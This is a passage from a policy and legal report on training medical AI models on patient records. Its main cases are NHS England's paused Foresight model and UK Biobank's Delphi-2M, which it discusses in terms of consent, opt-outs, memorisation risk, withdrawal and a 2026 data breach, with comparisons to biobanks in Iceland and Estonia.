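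The developer has to supply the evidence. It should document how it selected and reduced the data, what it did during training to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted attacks. In one such attack, membership inference, someone tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the evidence is inadequate, a regulator may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

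Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that would be hard to judge. A user asks a model for a typical brain scan, and it produces a near-copy of a real patient's scan. The copy has no name on it, and they consider the risk from a single scan limited. The risk grows if the user knows which hospital's tumour clinic supplied the training data, or can confirm that a certain person's scan was included. As with coded records, much depends on what other information the user has.

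### Models trained unlawfully

If a company had trained a diagnostic model on Crossway records in 2021 without consent or authorisation, the consequences under Opinion 28/2024 would depend on whether the model still contained personal data and who was using it.

If the model contained personal data and the company used it itself, a regulator would have to decide whether the unlawful training made the later use unlawful too. A hospital that bought the model would need to make its own checks before using it, such as asking where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. A hospital that overlooked a published CNIL decision would struggle to show that it had checked properly.

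If the model was anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to its use, and the unlawful training would not in itself make that use unlawful. The hospital would still need a lawful basis to feed new patients' records into the model.

Regulators can still fine the company for the training, restrict the processing or order the company to delete the unlawfully used data. If that is not enough, they can order it to delete the whole data set or the model, provided that doing so is proportionate.

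These rules give developers a good reason to build models that do not reveal patients' records. They may also let a company pay a fine and keep a valuable model built on records it had no right to use. The EDPB did not analyse the extra conditions for health data in this opinion, so it is unclear whether a breach of Article 9 during training should have stricter consequences.

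## Foresight, a model trained on 57 million NHS records

Foresight is an AI model that predicts what will happen next in a patient's medical history. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained it on the coded records of about 57 million people in England, close to the whole population. They worked inside the secure data environment of NHS England, which runs the health service there. The partners announced the project in May 2025. NHS England paused it about four weeks later, after family doctors complained that the model had been trained on records collected for Covid-19 research. There is no public sign that the project has resumed.

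The dispute over Foresight is mainly about purpose, and whether permission granted in 2020 for pandemic research covered training a general medical model more than three years later. Unlike the Royal Free, NHS England did not give a company a copy of the records.

### A language model for medical events

In *Foresight*, a slide presentation from the development team, Ellershaw (2025) compares the model to GPT, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. GPT learns to predict the next word in a text, while Foresight learns to predict the next event in a patient's record.

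The researchers turn each record into a sequence of tokens, the units that a language model reads. Some tokens give fixed facts about the patient, some mark the date and the patient's age, and the rest stand for coded events such as a diagnosis, an operation or a prescription. The vocabulary has about 40,000 tokens, many of them from standard medical coding systems. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token and adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. The researchers can then use it to generate many possible continuations of one patient's history. If 30 out of 1,000 continuations included a heart attack within a year, for example, the estimated risk would be 3 per cent.

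Press reports, including one by ZME Science, describe Foresight as based on Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Ellershaw's slides describe a Llama architecture with 243 million parameters, while the smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion. Training took four days on eight graphics processors. The slides describe the parameters as "randomly initialized", which suggests that the team borrowed only the design and did not start from the parameters Meta had trained on text. If so, anything Foresight can predict about illness comes from patients' records.

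An earlier version used much richer data from far fewer people. *Foresight* (2022) used all the available free text in King's College Hospital's records from 1999 to January 2021, plus notes on people with serious mental illness from a second London trust and a public data set from an American intensive care unit. Software then picked out the medical concepts in the text. The national version has no clinicians' notes, blood test results or scans. Richard Dobson, one of the lead researchers, called its data "broad but shallow" in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the version of the announcement published by NIHR UCLH BRC, a hospital research centre.

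The team wanted national data because small data sets contain few people with rare diseases and often under-represent minorities. Chris Tomlinson, the other lead researcher, argued that a model meant to benefit all patients with all conditions must be trained on data from all of them. This is a sound statistical argument for a large, varied data set, but it does not show that the researchers needed data on everyone in the country.

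### What the researchers could use

According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, or about 175 per person. The team's own figures range from about 8 billion events for 57 million people, given by Ellershaw, to 13 billion for 51 million, given in the poster *Foresight-SDE* by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues. The figures may describe different versions of the training set.

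Sources also differ on the number of data sets. Ellershaw lists eight. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity that arranged the access, lists 29 that the researchers accessed in *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register. They include family doctors' records, hospital and emergency visits, dispensed medicines, maternity care, talking therapies, mental health services and deaths. If the model needed only eight of these data sets, the researchers had access to more than they needed. The ICO criticised the Royal Free on similar grounds, although a researcher who can open a file inside a locked environment poses less risk than a company that holds a copy.

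The environment was central to the project's case for public trust. NHS England removes names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers from the records before approved researchers work on them there, and NHS staff check any result before it leaves. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power, including the environment's first cluster of several graphics processors, but NHS England says that neither company could see the data, the model or its outputs. These controls reduce the risk of a leak or of a company taking a copy, but they do not establish whether the researchers had permission for this particular use.

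### The pandemic collection and the emergency notices

GPs (family doctors) in England are controllers of their patients' records, so a national body needs legal authority to collect those records. In 2020 the health secretary issued the COVID-19 Public Health Directions, which required NHS Digital (now part of NHS England) to collect data for the pandemic response. NHS Digital then sent GP practices a data provision notice, which legally obliged them to supply the data.

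The result was a national data set called GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research. medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy, says in a complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), that the data set holds the coded medical history of every patient who had not opted out through their practice. The collection was for Covid-19 purposes only, and it was still running in 2025.

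The health secretary also issued emergency notices under the Control of Patient Information Regulations 2002 (COPI notices). They required NHS bodies and GPs to share confidential records for Covid-19 purposes and lifted the duty of confidentiality for that sharing. The general notices lapsed in the summer of 2022, though medConfidential puts their expiry in 2023. Foresight was not approved until December 2023, so it could not rely on them. It depended instead on the 2020 directions, which were still in force but were also limited to Covid-19 purposes.

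### The consortium and its approval board

The researchers joined an existing project rather than applying to NHS England for one of their own. It began in 2020, when a group of universities obtained access to national records to study Covid-19 and cardiovascular disease. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which is legally part of HDR UK, coordinates this consortium. Its agreement with NHS England eventually covered 49 linked data sets, by medConfidential's count, and more than 100 separate projects.

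The centre's own Approvals and Oversight Board chose the projects. Under the consortium's written procedure, which medConfidential quotes, researchers submitted proposals and the board approved them, approved them with conditions or rejected them. Decisions took a month on average. Members of the public helped review Foresight. HDR UK's register lists the project's start date as 3 December 2023 and its latest approval date as 22 December.

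Two NHS England advisory groups normally look at such uses. The Advisory Group for Data reviews applications for NHS records. If GP data are involved, NHS England's published procedure also includes a review by the Profession Advisory Group, whose members come from the British Medical Association (BMA), the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) and NHS England's own confidentiality office. According to medConfidential, neither group's minutes from before the announcement mention the Foresight model. medConfidential also found an entry for the consortium in NHS England's public register of data uses, but none for the project.

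NHS England replied that the Profession Advisory Group had reviewed the consortium's agreement, as Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports. Both accounts can be true. The group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, according to February 2024 minutes quoted in the complaint. Those discussions took place more than two years before the consortium's board approved a generative model under the agreement.

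Whether that was enough depends on how much the agreement let the board decide. medConfidential points out that NHS England's register entry rules out sub-licensing, and infers that the board had no power to admit new projects. That inference is not conclusive, because a university already party to an agreement does not need a sub-licence to start another study under it. A stronger reason for a fresh review is how unusual the project was. NHS England accepted that Foresight was "novel" in minutes of a meeting on 15 May 2025. A group that discussed heart disease research in 2020 is very unlikely to have considered a model of this kind.

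### From the announcement to the pause

The partners announced Foresight on 7 May 2025 (NIHR Maudsley BRC, 2025). They said the model could help predict heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses, allowing the NHS to intervene earlier. Two cabinet ministers praised the model.

The doctors' representatives learned from the publicity what the GP records had been used for. On 29 May the joint GP IT committee of the BMA and the RCGP emailed NHS England, asking it to refer itself to the ICO and to stop processing the data in the meantime. David Wrigley, a BMA representative, told Pulse that it was unclear whether the correct processes had been followed (*NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*). Kamila Hawthorne, who chairs the RCGP, said in a statement that patients must be able to trust that their data is not used "beyond what they've given permission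 for" (RCGP, 2025).

Hawthorne's wording overstates the patients' role. Nobody had asked them individually about Covid-19 research either, since the practices supplied the records under a legal notice. Patients did have a public promise about what the records would be used for, and the doctors had handed them over on the same understanding.

By 4 June NHS England had agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer, who monitors its compliance with data protection law, carried out a review. According to medConfidential, the Advisory Group for Data's minutes from 5 June record that NHS England also stopped letting the consortium approve its own projects and required new ones to come to the advisory group.

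On 12 June the group reviewed the pending projects that the consortium's board had already approved, and did not support most of them. So the board had been approving proposals that did not satisfy NHS England's own advisers. Those were different studies, however, and the result does not show that Foresight would have failed.

medConfidential sent its complaint to the ICO on 6 July. It argued that the data protection officer was asking too narrow a question, and that NHS England was in effect investigating its own decisions. The BMA had complained to the ICO as well.

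### What is known of the outcome

Neither NHS England nor the ICO appears to have published a report on its investigation. When someone requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO logged the outcome as "Information partially withheld" (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 26 September 2025).

The only detailed account of the findings comes from an opponent, medConfidential. Its 2026 post, *The Adolescent Health Study*, says the ICO decided that NHS England was the controller and HDR UK was not, so the complaint against HDR UK lapsed. The post also says the ICO found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted NHS England's view that it was Covid-19 research. If this is right, the ICO treated the matter largely as a procedural failure.

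HDR UK had told the ICO that NHS England made all the decisions. medConfidential disputes this, citing two passages from a preprint about the model that the researchers posted in August 2026. According to one, people who want access to the data should write to the Data Science Centre first. In the other, the researchers say that "CS", whom medConfidential identifies as Cathie Sudlow, then HDR UK's chief scientist, "coordinated approvals for and access to data". Neither passage proves much, since an organisation can receive applications and coordinate approvals without having the final say. The board's written power to approve or reject projects is better evidence that HDR UK helped to decide what the records were used for and was therefore a controller.

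According to the preprint, the researchers had trained several versions of the model, one of them on the full data set, and had begun to measure its predictions. They had not yet asked NHS England to release any results when it suspended their access. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential asks what the 2025 publicity was based on. The criticism is fair for NHS England's case study, which states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" although no outsider had seen a result. It is less fair for the announcement, which mostly described what the model could do and cited the earlier tests in two hospital trusts.

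NHS England's web page still described the project as paused when medConfidential wrote about the preprint in 2026. The campaigners also reported that the team had not submitted the project to the Advisory Group for Data. Researchers on other consortium studies did return to the group with better applications. The group advised NHS England to check any later changes to eight of these studies against the 2020 directions, and to ensure that applications disclosed any plan to build models.

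medConfidential reports that a new direction in 2026 authorised wider use of the pandemic GP data, so future projects may not need to show a link to Covid-19. But the new direction does not retroactively authorise earlier uses. If the government needed it to allow general research, the old direction presumably did not permit such research.

### Whether it was Covid-19 research

The approved project was titled "a generative AI model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic". According to HDR UK's register, doctors in 2020 had to work out quickly who was most vulnerable, but their prediction tools each answered one narrow question. A general model could answer new questions in the next pandemic. The planned tests fit this purpose. Ellershaw said the team meant to predict the risk of about 1,500 diseases, both in the 30 days after a Covid-19 infection and over the whole of 2023,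 and to compare the results by age, sex and ethnicity.

The slides also state that the data were available only for Covid-19 research, and the announcement says the model was "currently restricted to Covid-related research". medConfidential complains that the press briefing omitted this limit and that the partners added it to web pages after the outcry.

The same documents describe a much wider ambition. The register promises "a single model for all diseases in all individuals" and links it to the government's plans for British foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Ellershaw lists three aims. Only one, predicting the direct and indirect effects of Covid-19, concerns the pandemic. The other two are to show that the NHS can train AI on national data and to stimulate debate about how it should use such data for all patients.

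The pandemic delayed operations, closed clinics and changed how people lived, so almost any illness in England between 2020 and 2023 could count as one of its "indirect effects". If that is enough, the limit on what the data may be used for excludes very little. The tests the team planned were plausibly Covid-19 research, but the model was useful for far more, and its makers evidently valued it for that reason. The difference would hardly matter for an ordinary statistical study, which ends with its results, but a trained model can be put to other uses afterwards, and the researchers said they were exploring them.

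### Whether the records are personal data

The announcement said that "personal information has been stripped away" from the records, and the British Heart Foundation called them "anonymous". medConfidential replied that they are pseudonymised, because a code still links the events in each patient's history. It gave the example of a woman with three children. NHS England removes the children's dates of birth, but the dates of her maternity care remain, and almost certainly only one woman has that combination of dates. Anyone who recognised her by them could read the rest of her history.

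Foresight's data resemble those in the French case against Cegedim Santé, where a persistent code and a few exact dates were enough to trace a patient, but they cover far more kinds of care. For NHS England, which created the codes, the records are clearly personal data. The researchers had a better argument that the records were not personal data for them, since they had no key and could not take anything out to compare with other sources. But a researcher might still recognise the history of a friend or a public figure, and only the rules against looking would then protect that person.

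medConfidential says that by 2026 the ICO and NHS England also accepted that the data were personal. In the complaint a year earlier, it had described NHS England as insisting that the project involved no personal data at all. NHS England's register labelled such data sets anonymised under an ICO code from 2012, which the ICO has since replaced with guidance that pseudonymised data remain personal.

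### The national data opt-out

Patients in England can tell health organisations not to use their confidential information for research or planning by registering a national data opt-out online, by telephone or in the NHS App. This does not affect their own care. A separate opt-out at the GP practice stops identifiable records from leaving the practice for purposes other than care.

In 2022, more than three million patients, about one in twenty, had a national opt-out, according to NHS statistics. More than a million people had opted out in the summer of 2021, when the government tried to set up a permanent national collection of GP records for planning and research. It shelved that plan within weeks.

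The national opt-out does not apply if the law requires the disclosure, if the patient has agreed to a particular study, or if the information is needed to control an infectious disease. It also does not apply to data that NHS England regards as anonymised. NHS England relied on the infectious disease exception for the pandemic data, and medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate for real pandemic work. Practice-level opt-outs kept people out of the GP data set, but someone who had registered only the national opt-out could be in every part of Foresight's training data. At an opt-out rate of one in twenty, that could be between two and three million people.

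If Foresight was not really Covid-19 research, the infectious disease exception did not cover it. NHS England could still have argued that the records were anonymised, which is why the disagreement over whether they were personal data matters to people who opted out. The researchers could not have excluded these people themselves, because the records they saw did not show who had opted out.

Removing these people now would require retraining the model, since nobody can simply delete one patient's influence from its 243 million parameters. Training took only four days on eight processors, so NHS England could filter the records and have the team repeat the training at modest cost. The model would lose some accuracy if people who opt out differ medically from the rest, but the GP data already had gaps of this kind.

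### Whether the model may leave the environment

For now, the model remains in the environment. Ellershaw states that it and its predictions are kept there under the same agreement as the data, and in July 2025 medConfidential understood that the model was in a locked folder.

The environment's usual checks are not designed for releasing a model. When a researcher asks to take out a table, NHS staff can check whether any figure describes so few people that someone might recognise them. Staff cannot inspect 243 million parameters this way. The model is too small to contain all its training data, which has about 33 recorded events for every parameter, but it could still have retained some unusual histories. Researchers have extracted training records from other models, so NHS England would need to test what this one reveals. medConfidential says the team had not assessed whether personal data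 were embedded in it.

medConfidential would keep such models inside permanently and release only what researchers learn from them. Its example is the RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments, which found that a steroid, dexamethasone, helped certain groups of patients. Doctors could read that result, question it and act on it without the underlying records. A finding of this kind is also much easier to check for privacy than a model.

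This would suit some of the uses the team has in mind, such as forecasting demand for hospital beds or simulating a clinical trial, because analysts could do the work inside the environment and take out the totals. It would not suit a tool that warns a doctor about a particular patient, because the environment holds only coded records. Either the model would have to move to a hospital's computers, or the NHS would have to build a way to send named patients' histories to it and return the predictions. The researchers also hope to test Foresight in other countries. Scientists there could train a new model with the same software, but that would not show how well the English model works on their patients.

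The preprint calls for "real-time model deployment", which medConfidential interprets as a plan to interfere in treatment without regulatory oversight. But in the passage medConfidential quotes, the researchers ask for rigorous evaluation in clinical settings to provide evidence for regulators. They would still need NHS England's permission to use the model in those settings. An agreement limited to Covid-19 research is a poor basis for routine care, even if tests showed that the model revealed no information about individuals.

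medConfidential also reports that HDR UK has applied to move its processing from NHS England's environment to a smaller one in Wales. If NHS England agreed, other officials would decide which results could leave, and under the English Health Bill, as medConfidential describes it, they could apply their own local rules to records from the whole UK.

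## UK Biobank and consent given before generative AI

UK Biobank, a charity that collects health data for research, asked its volunteers for consent, unlike Foresight, which was trained on the records of people nobody had asked. About 500,000 people, nearly all aged 40 to 69, signed UK Biobank's consent form between 2006 and 2010, years before anyone trained a generative model on medical histories. In September 2025, researchers published Delphi-2M, a model trained on the volunteers' data to predict more than 1,000 diseases. The consent is broad enough to cover that research, but UK Biobank did not tell volunteers what could happen to a finished model, and withdrawing now does not undo the use of a volunteer's data in training Delphi-2M.

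### What the volunteers agreed to

Volunteers used a touchscreen to agree to the seven statements in UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006), then signed. The most important statement permitted access to their medical records and long-term use of their information "for health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)". They also gave up all rights to their blood and urine samples and accepted that they would not benefit financially, for example if research led to a new treatment.

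UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010) said that the project would follow volunteers' health for many years through their full medical records and give researchers the data without identifying details. Those researchers might work abroad or "in commercial companies looking for new treatments". Insurers and employers would not receive "any individual's information, samples or test results". Volunteers could not choose which types of research to allow, so anyone who wanted that choice could not join.

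They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, at one of three levels:

- **No further contact:** UK Biobank stops contacting the volunteer but keeps collecting and using their health records.
- **No further access:** it also stops collecting new records, but researchers can still use the earlier data.
- **No further use:** researchers can no longer obtain any of the volunteer's data, and UK Biobank destroys the samples.

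Even at the last level, the leaflet warned, UK Biobank could not remove a volunteer's data from analyses that researchers had already done.

In its privacy notice, UK Biobank relies on the public interest, rather than consent, as its lawful basis under data protection law, but undertakes to comply with the consent as well. The consent still matters for the NHS's separate duty of confidentiality when the NHS hands over identifiable records. UK Biobank (2018) concluded that volunteers would expect its use of their data because it had explained that use in the leaflet and the form. That reasoning is weaker for AI, since neither document mentions trained models.

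### How UK Biobank decides who gets access

The Ethics and Governance Framework of 2007 brought these promises together and set the policy on access. Two of the funders, the Wellcome Trust and the Medical Research Council, created an independent council to oversee the framework and report publicly on whether UK Biobank followed it. That council no longer exists, and an Ethics Advisory Committee now comments on some applications.

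UK Biobank (2026), a report by its oversight committee, describes the application process. An institution must have a record of genuine health research and must not operate from a country under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff check the background of each researcher. The institution then describes its project, confirms that the work is health-related and in the public interest, and chooses the level of data it needs. Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford, reviews applications, and its director attends Access Committee meetings. The Access Committee can refer difficult cases to the ethics committee or a panel of participants. A successful applicant signs a three-year contract that forbids it to pass on the data and requires it to publish its findings. The applicant does not need its own research ethics approval, because UK Biobank's approval covers the project.

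Companies have to pass the same test as universities, but some have had earlier access to data. Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson helped pay for sequencing the volunteers' genomes and got nine months' exclusive access to the results, according to UKRI's *World’s largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*.

The rules have also loosened since access opened in 2012. At first, researchers received specific data to answer a question they had set in advance. In 2016 and 2017, the Access Committee began to allow exploratory projects on broader data. A model that predicts every disease at once fits the later policy much better than the original, though the volunteers' consent had not changed.

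Critics doubt that the checks are strict enough. medConfidential (2026) looked into four projects and thought only one seemed superficially fine. Another belonged to Flying Troika, which describes itself as a "pure AI driven research lab" and also offers consulting. Four projects are too few to show how often the checks fail, but medConfidential points out that UK Biobank does not publish what each project received, which makes a better survey difficult.

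### How Delphi-2M works

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model adapted from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Like Foresight, Delphi-2M treats a medical history as a sequence of tokens, but it is far smaller, with 2.2 million parameters and a vocabulary of 1,258 tokens. Most tokens stand for a person's first diagnosis with a particular disease. The model also takes in sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 participants and kept data from another 100,639 for validation.

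They made two main changes to GPT-2. A language model tracks the position of each word, whereas Delphi-2M tracks the person's age at each event. It also predicts when the next event will happen, by estimating a daily rate for each disease and for death. If a rate λ stayed constant, the chance of that diagnosis within t days would be:

1 − e^(−λt)

A rate of 0.0001 per day, for example, gives an event about a 3.6 per cent chance of occurring within a year. The model updates its rates whenever a new event enters the history. The researchers add "no event" tokens at random, on average one every five years, so that the model keeps adjusting the risks of people who stay healthy.

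The researchers simulate a future by drawing the next event and its date from these rates, adding it to the history and repeating. If they start from birth, they get a complete medical history for a fictional person.

The model scored an average of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance, on participants held back for testing, and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. Delphi-2M did about as well as standard risk scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia, but worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, for diabetes. Its simulated futures were often wrong for individuals but matched disease rates in the whole group much better. In the first simulated year, 17 per cent of the predicted diagnoses were correct, compared with 12 to 13 per cent for predictions from age and sex alone.

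The researchers then applied the trained model to Danish registry records of 1.93 million people, without adjusting it. Its average score was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on later British data. The Danes had not individually consented, because Denmark's registries cover the whole population and Danish law allows their use in research. The researchers used the Danish records only to test the model, so the records did not affect its parameters.

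The Danish result is also relevant to a common argument against relying on consent, that volunteers differ from everyone else. UK Biobank's volunteers are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population, and all of them lived long enough to join. Even so, the model lost little accuracy in a national population. Denmark is similar to Britain and the test covered only people aged 50 to 80, so the loss might be greater in other countries or age groups.

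### Who may have the trained model

The developers put Delphi-2M's code on GitHub, but UK Biobank's rules restrict access to the trained model, according to The Decoder's *Delphi-2M predicts disease risks for over 1000 conditions using health records*.

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* sets out those rules. Researchers own the models they train but must return the parameters, which UK Biobank can offer to other approved researchers. They may share a trained model with outsiders unless it could reproduce participants' records, generate equivalent real or synthetic records, or otherwise substitute for the data. Delphi-2M generates synthetic records by design, so the ban on sharing seems to apply to it.

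Shmatko and colleagues see synthetic records as a way to protect privacy. They trained a second version of the model only on synthetic records, and it scored 0.74. They also found that the synthetic records resembled those of the training participants no more closely than real records from the checking group did. This is good evidence that the model does not routinely copy people's records, but someone who already knows part of a volunteer's history might still be able to use the model to recover more of it.

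A weakness of the policy is that it leaves researchers to judge whether their own models are safe to share, although they have an interest in sharing them. In June 2026 the oversight committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that users could prompt trained models to reproduce participants' data, and called for a faster review of the problem. Two other British research resources, UK LLC and Genomics England, do not let any trained model leave their secure environments, although Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* allows researchers to export suitable results.

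### Whether the consent covers Delphi-2M

UK Biobank told volunteers that researchers might work out why some people develop particular diseases and others do not. Delphi-2M addresses almost exactly that question. Epidemiologists have long used this kind of data to calculate risk scores, and a generative model can be seen as a more elaborate way of doing so. Volunteers also knew that they could not choose between types of research. Broad consent would be of little use if every new statistical method required new consent.

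A risk score usually predicts one outcome, but Delphi-2M can predict the risk of more than 1,000 diseases and generate synthetic patients. Volunteers agreed that approved researchers could analyse their data under UK Biobank's supervision. Once a model is released outside that supervision, people UK Biobank never vetted can benefit from the data. The leaflet and consent form described only one commercial use, the search for new treatments. That would be an objection to a company training a commercial risk calculator, but not to Delphi-2M, whose developers work mainly at universities and research institutes.

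The consent wording, "health-related research", is borderline: it is broader than "cancer research", the EDPB's example of acceptable breadth, but narrower than "scientific research", its example of excessive breadth. The EDPB's guidelines do not bind UK Biobank, and consent is not its lawful basis anyway.

On balance, the consent covers training Delphi-2M and using it for research. It is a poor basis for using the model to plan hospital budgets or price insurance, because neither is research.

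UK Biobank could at least tell volunteers about AI and remind them that they can withdraw. In spring 2026 it contacted about 425,000 of them by email or post within ten days about a data breach. Asking everyone for fresh consent would be harder because about 57,000 participants had died and UK Biobank had lost touch with another 9,000. Research would therefore lose the data of people who had agreed to its use even after their death.

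### Insurers and the promise in the leaflet

*The Observer* and *The Guardian* reported that insurance companies had used UK Biobank's data. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* notes that UK Biobank denied sharing sensitive health data with insurers. The disagreement is partly about what the leaflet meant when it promised not to give insurers "any individual's information". Sharing de-identified data does not break that promise if it covers only information about named people. But each row still describes one individual, and a volunteer could easily have taken the promise to mean that insurers would get no data at all.

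UK Biobank no longer accepts applications from insurance companies, according to Yale School of Public Health's *UK Biobank*. Shmatko and colleagues say Delphi-type models could inform insurers, among others, mainly by forecasting disease across populations. If someone else trained the model, an insurer could use such a forecast without receiving any volunteer's data. That would keep to the wording of the promise, but it would probably surprise some of the people who relied on it.

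### Missing records from family doctors

Volunteers gave UK Biobank permission to use their full medical records, but for years it did not have a complete set of their GP records. A patient's consent allows a GP practice to share those records but does not require it to. The Foresight dispute was almost the reverse, because the model was trained on GP records without asking patients for consent.

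Because some participants had hospital records but no GP records, or the other way round, Delphi-2M partly learned which source was available. It predicted diseases recorded only in hospitals about ten times as often for people who already had another hospital record. Some of that difference is real, since people who have been in hospital are often sicker, but the researchers think some of it comes from the missing data.

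UK Biobank is now due to receive the GP records. In 2025 it agreed with the government and NHS England that researchers would not see the records on its online platform until it could check every file researchers took out. It had not built the system for checking files when the data breach occurred.

### Volunteers' data for sale in 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 related listings. Most offered analysis services or public statistics, but three appeared to offer data about individual participants, including one that appeared to cover all 500,000 participants. According to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, the data could include sex, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, habits and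 measurements from biological samples.

Two Chinese hospitals said people outside their approved projects had exported the data through a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank could not verify these claims and has no clear explanation for the third listing. Its platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers export their results, and nobody checked whether those results contained participants' records. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

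Far more data had already left UK Biobank legitimately. Until 2024 most researchers downloaded the data they needed, and about 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted their copies when their contracts ended. Some researchers also accidentally posted participants' data on GitHub along with their code. UK Biobank prohibits putting its data into public generative models, but it is unlikely to notice if someone trains a model on a copy outside its platform.

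UK Biobank knows of no case in which anyone identified a participant without that person's help, though it might not hear of one if it occurred. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) repeats the campaign group's objection to Foresight's data, that a few known facts about someone are enough to find their full record.

UK Biobank apologised, banned the hospitals involved and closed the platform. It accepted all nine of the oversight committee's recommendations, including checking exports and removing old downloads, and planned to reopen the platform in stages from September (BioNews, *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*, 2026). UK Biobank is still not accepting applications for new projects but hopes to by the end of the year. An automated system for checking exports is due in 2027.

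medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* criticises the committee for interviewing only seven executives and two participants, all on one day, and for leaving out an alleged breach at Yale that UK Biobank's own chief executive had mentioned. The omission matters because it makes it harder to judge whether the problem extends beyond the Chinese hospitals.

By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed their withdrawal, about one in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact. Earlier reports about insurers had led to 31 withdrawals, and reports about Chinese researchers had led to 166. These low numbers suggest that most volunteers still support the project, or at least do not object enough to leave. They are not evidence that volunteers approve of AI training, which UK Biobank had not asked them about.

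### Withdrawing after a model is trained

If someone in Delphi-2M's training data chose "no further use" today, UK Biobank would stop giving that person's data to researchers, but the model's parameters would stay the same. UK Biobank could argue that training was a completed analysis, and the leaflet had warned volunteers that UK Biobank could not undo analyses already done.

That argument works well for a published table, which does not change, but less well for a model, which people can keep using to make new predictions. UK Biobank can also distribute the returned parameters to new projects, so a participant's data may still contribute to research after withdrawal. If the model had memorised that person's history, sharing the model would clearly break the promise of no further use.

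UK Biobank promises on its current website to destroy all the information and samples provided by a participant who withdraws completely, but its original leaflet allowed it to keep some information for audits. Neither covers what happens to models already trained on the data, and UK Biobank's AI policy does not require researchers to retrain them after a withdrawal.

As with Foresight, removing a participant's influence from Delphi-2M would mean retraining the model. This would probably reduce its accuracy only slightly, because only about 2,000 people (0.4 per cent of participants) had withdrawn completely by spring 2026, and many of them left before the researchers trained the model. A simple rule would be to train each new version only on current participants and stop distributing the old one.

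## Biobank consent in Iceland, Estonia, Finland and the United States

Iceland planned to put its whole population's medical records into a commercial database without asking anyone, but never built it. The Estonian Biobank, Finland's biobanks and the American All of Us programme mostly ask people to join, then use their data for research that was not specified when they joined. Their rules cover samples and records in detail but barely cover trained models. The clearest rule on models comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which since 2025 has treated a generative model trained on protected genomic data as a form of that data.

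### Presumed consent in Iceland

In December 1998 Iceland's parliament passed the Health Sector Database Act. It allowed a private company to copy the medical records of about 275,000 people into one database and profit from it. The government gave an exclusive 12-year licence to deCODE genetics, a Reykjavik company, in January 2000.

The Act presumed everyone's consent. The first version of the bill had no opt-out. Under the final Act, people who submitted a form by 17 June 1999, before the database existed, could keep all their records out of it. Anyone who opted out after that date could only stop the transfer of new records, although deCODE later agreed with the Icelandic Medical Association that people could also withdraw older information. About 20,000 people, or 7 per cent of the population, opted out.

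A one-way function was to replace each person's identity number with a code. Critics pointed out that anyone with access to the function could run the national register through it and match every name to its code. I-MED's hashed patient numbers in Australia had the same potential weakness.

The law relied heavily on supervision to manage such risks. The *Regulation on a Health Sector Database*, published by Persónuvernd, the Icelandic data protection authority, provided for an operating licence, a monitoring committee and a science ethics committee.

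The Supreme Court found this inadequate on 27 November 2003. Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir had asked the health authorities to keep her dead father's records out of the database, and they had refused. The court held that she could not exercise her father's rights for him, but that she had an interest of her own, because his records might reveal hereditary traits they shared. It also held that coding the identity number was not enough, since details such as age, home town and occupation could still identify someone. The constitution required parliament to protect privacy in the Act itself, and committees and licence terms could not make up for protections the Act lacked. The court recognised her right to stop the transfer.

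The judges did not reject presumed consent in principle, so a better-protected database with an opt-out might have been upheld. deCODE instead kept recruiting volunteers, and well over 100,000 Icelanders have given it samples with written consent. The American drug company Amgen bought deCODE in 2012, so people who had agreed to research by a local company ended up contributing to a foreign company's research.

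### One consent and a statute in Estonia

More than 210,000 people have joined the Estonian Biobank, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonia to Integrate Genetic Data into National Health Information System*. That is about 15 per cent of Estonia's population. The University of Tartu is the biobank's data controller.

Most of these donors joined under the Estonian parliament's *Human Genes Research Act* (2000), which a new Act replaced on 1 April 2026. Each donor signed a single consent that allowed the biobank to take a sample, compile a health history and a family tree, and use them for genetic research, public health research, statistics and the assessment of personal health risks. Partial or conditional consent was invalid, so a donor who supported cancer research but objected to research on behaviour had to accept both or stay out. The government's draft of the new Act, *Inimgeeniuuringute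 seadus* (2025), kept this rule.

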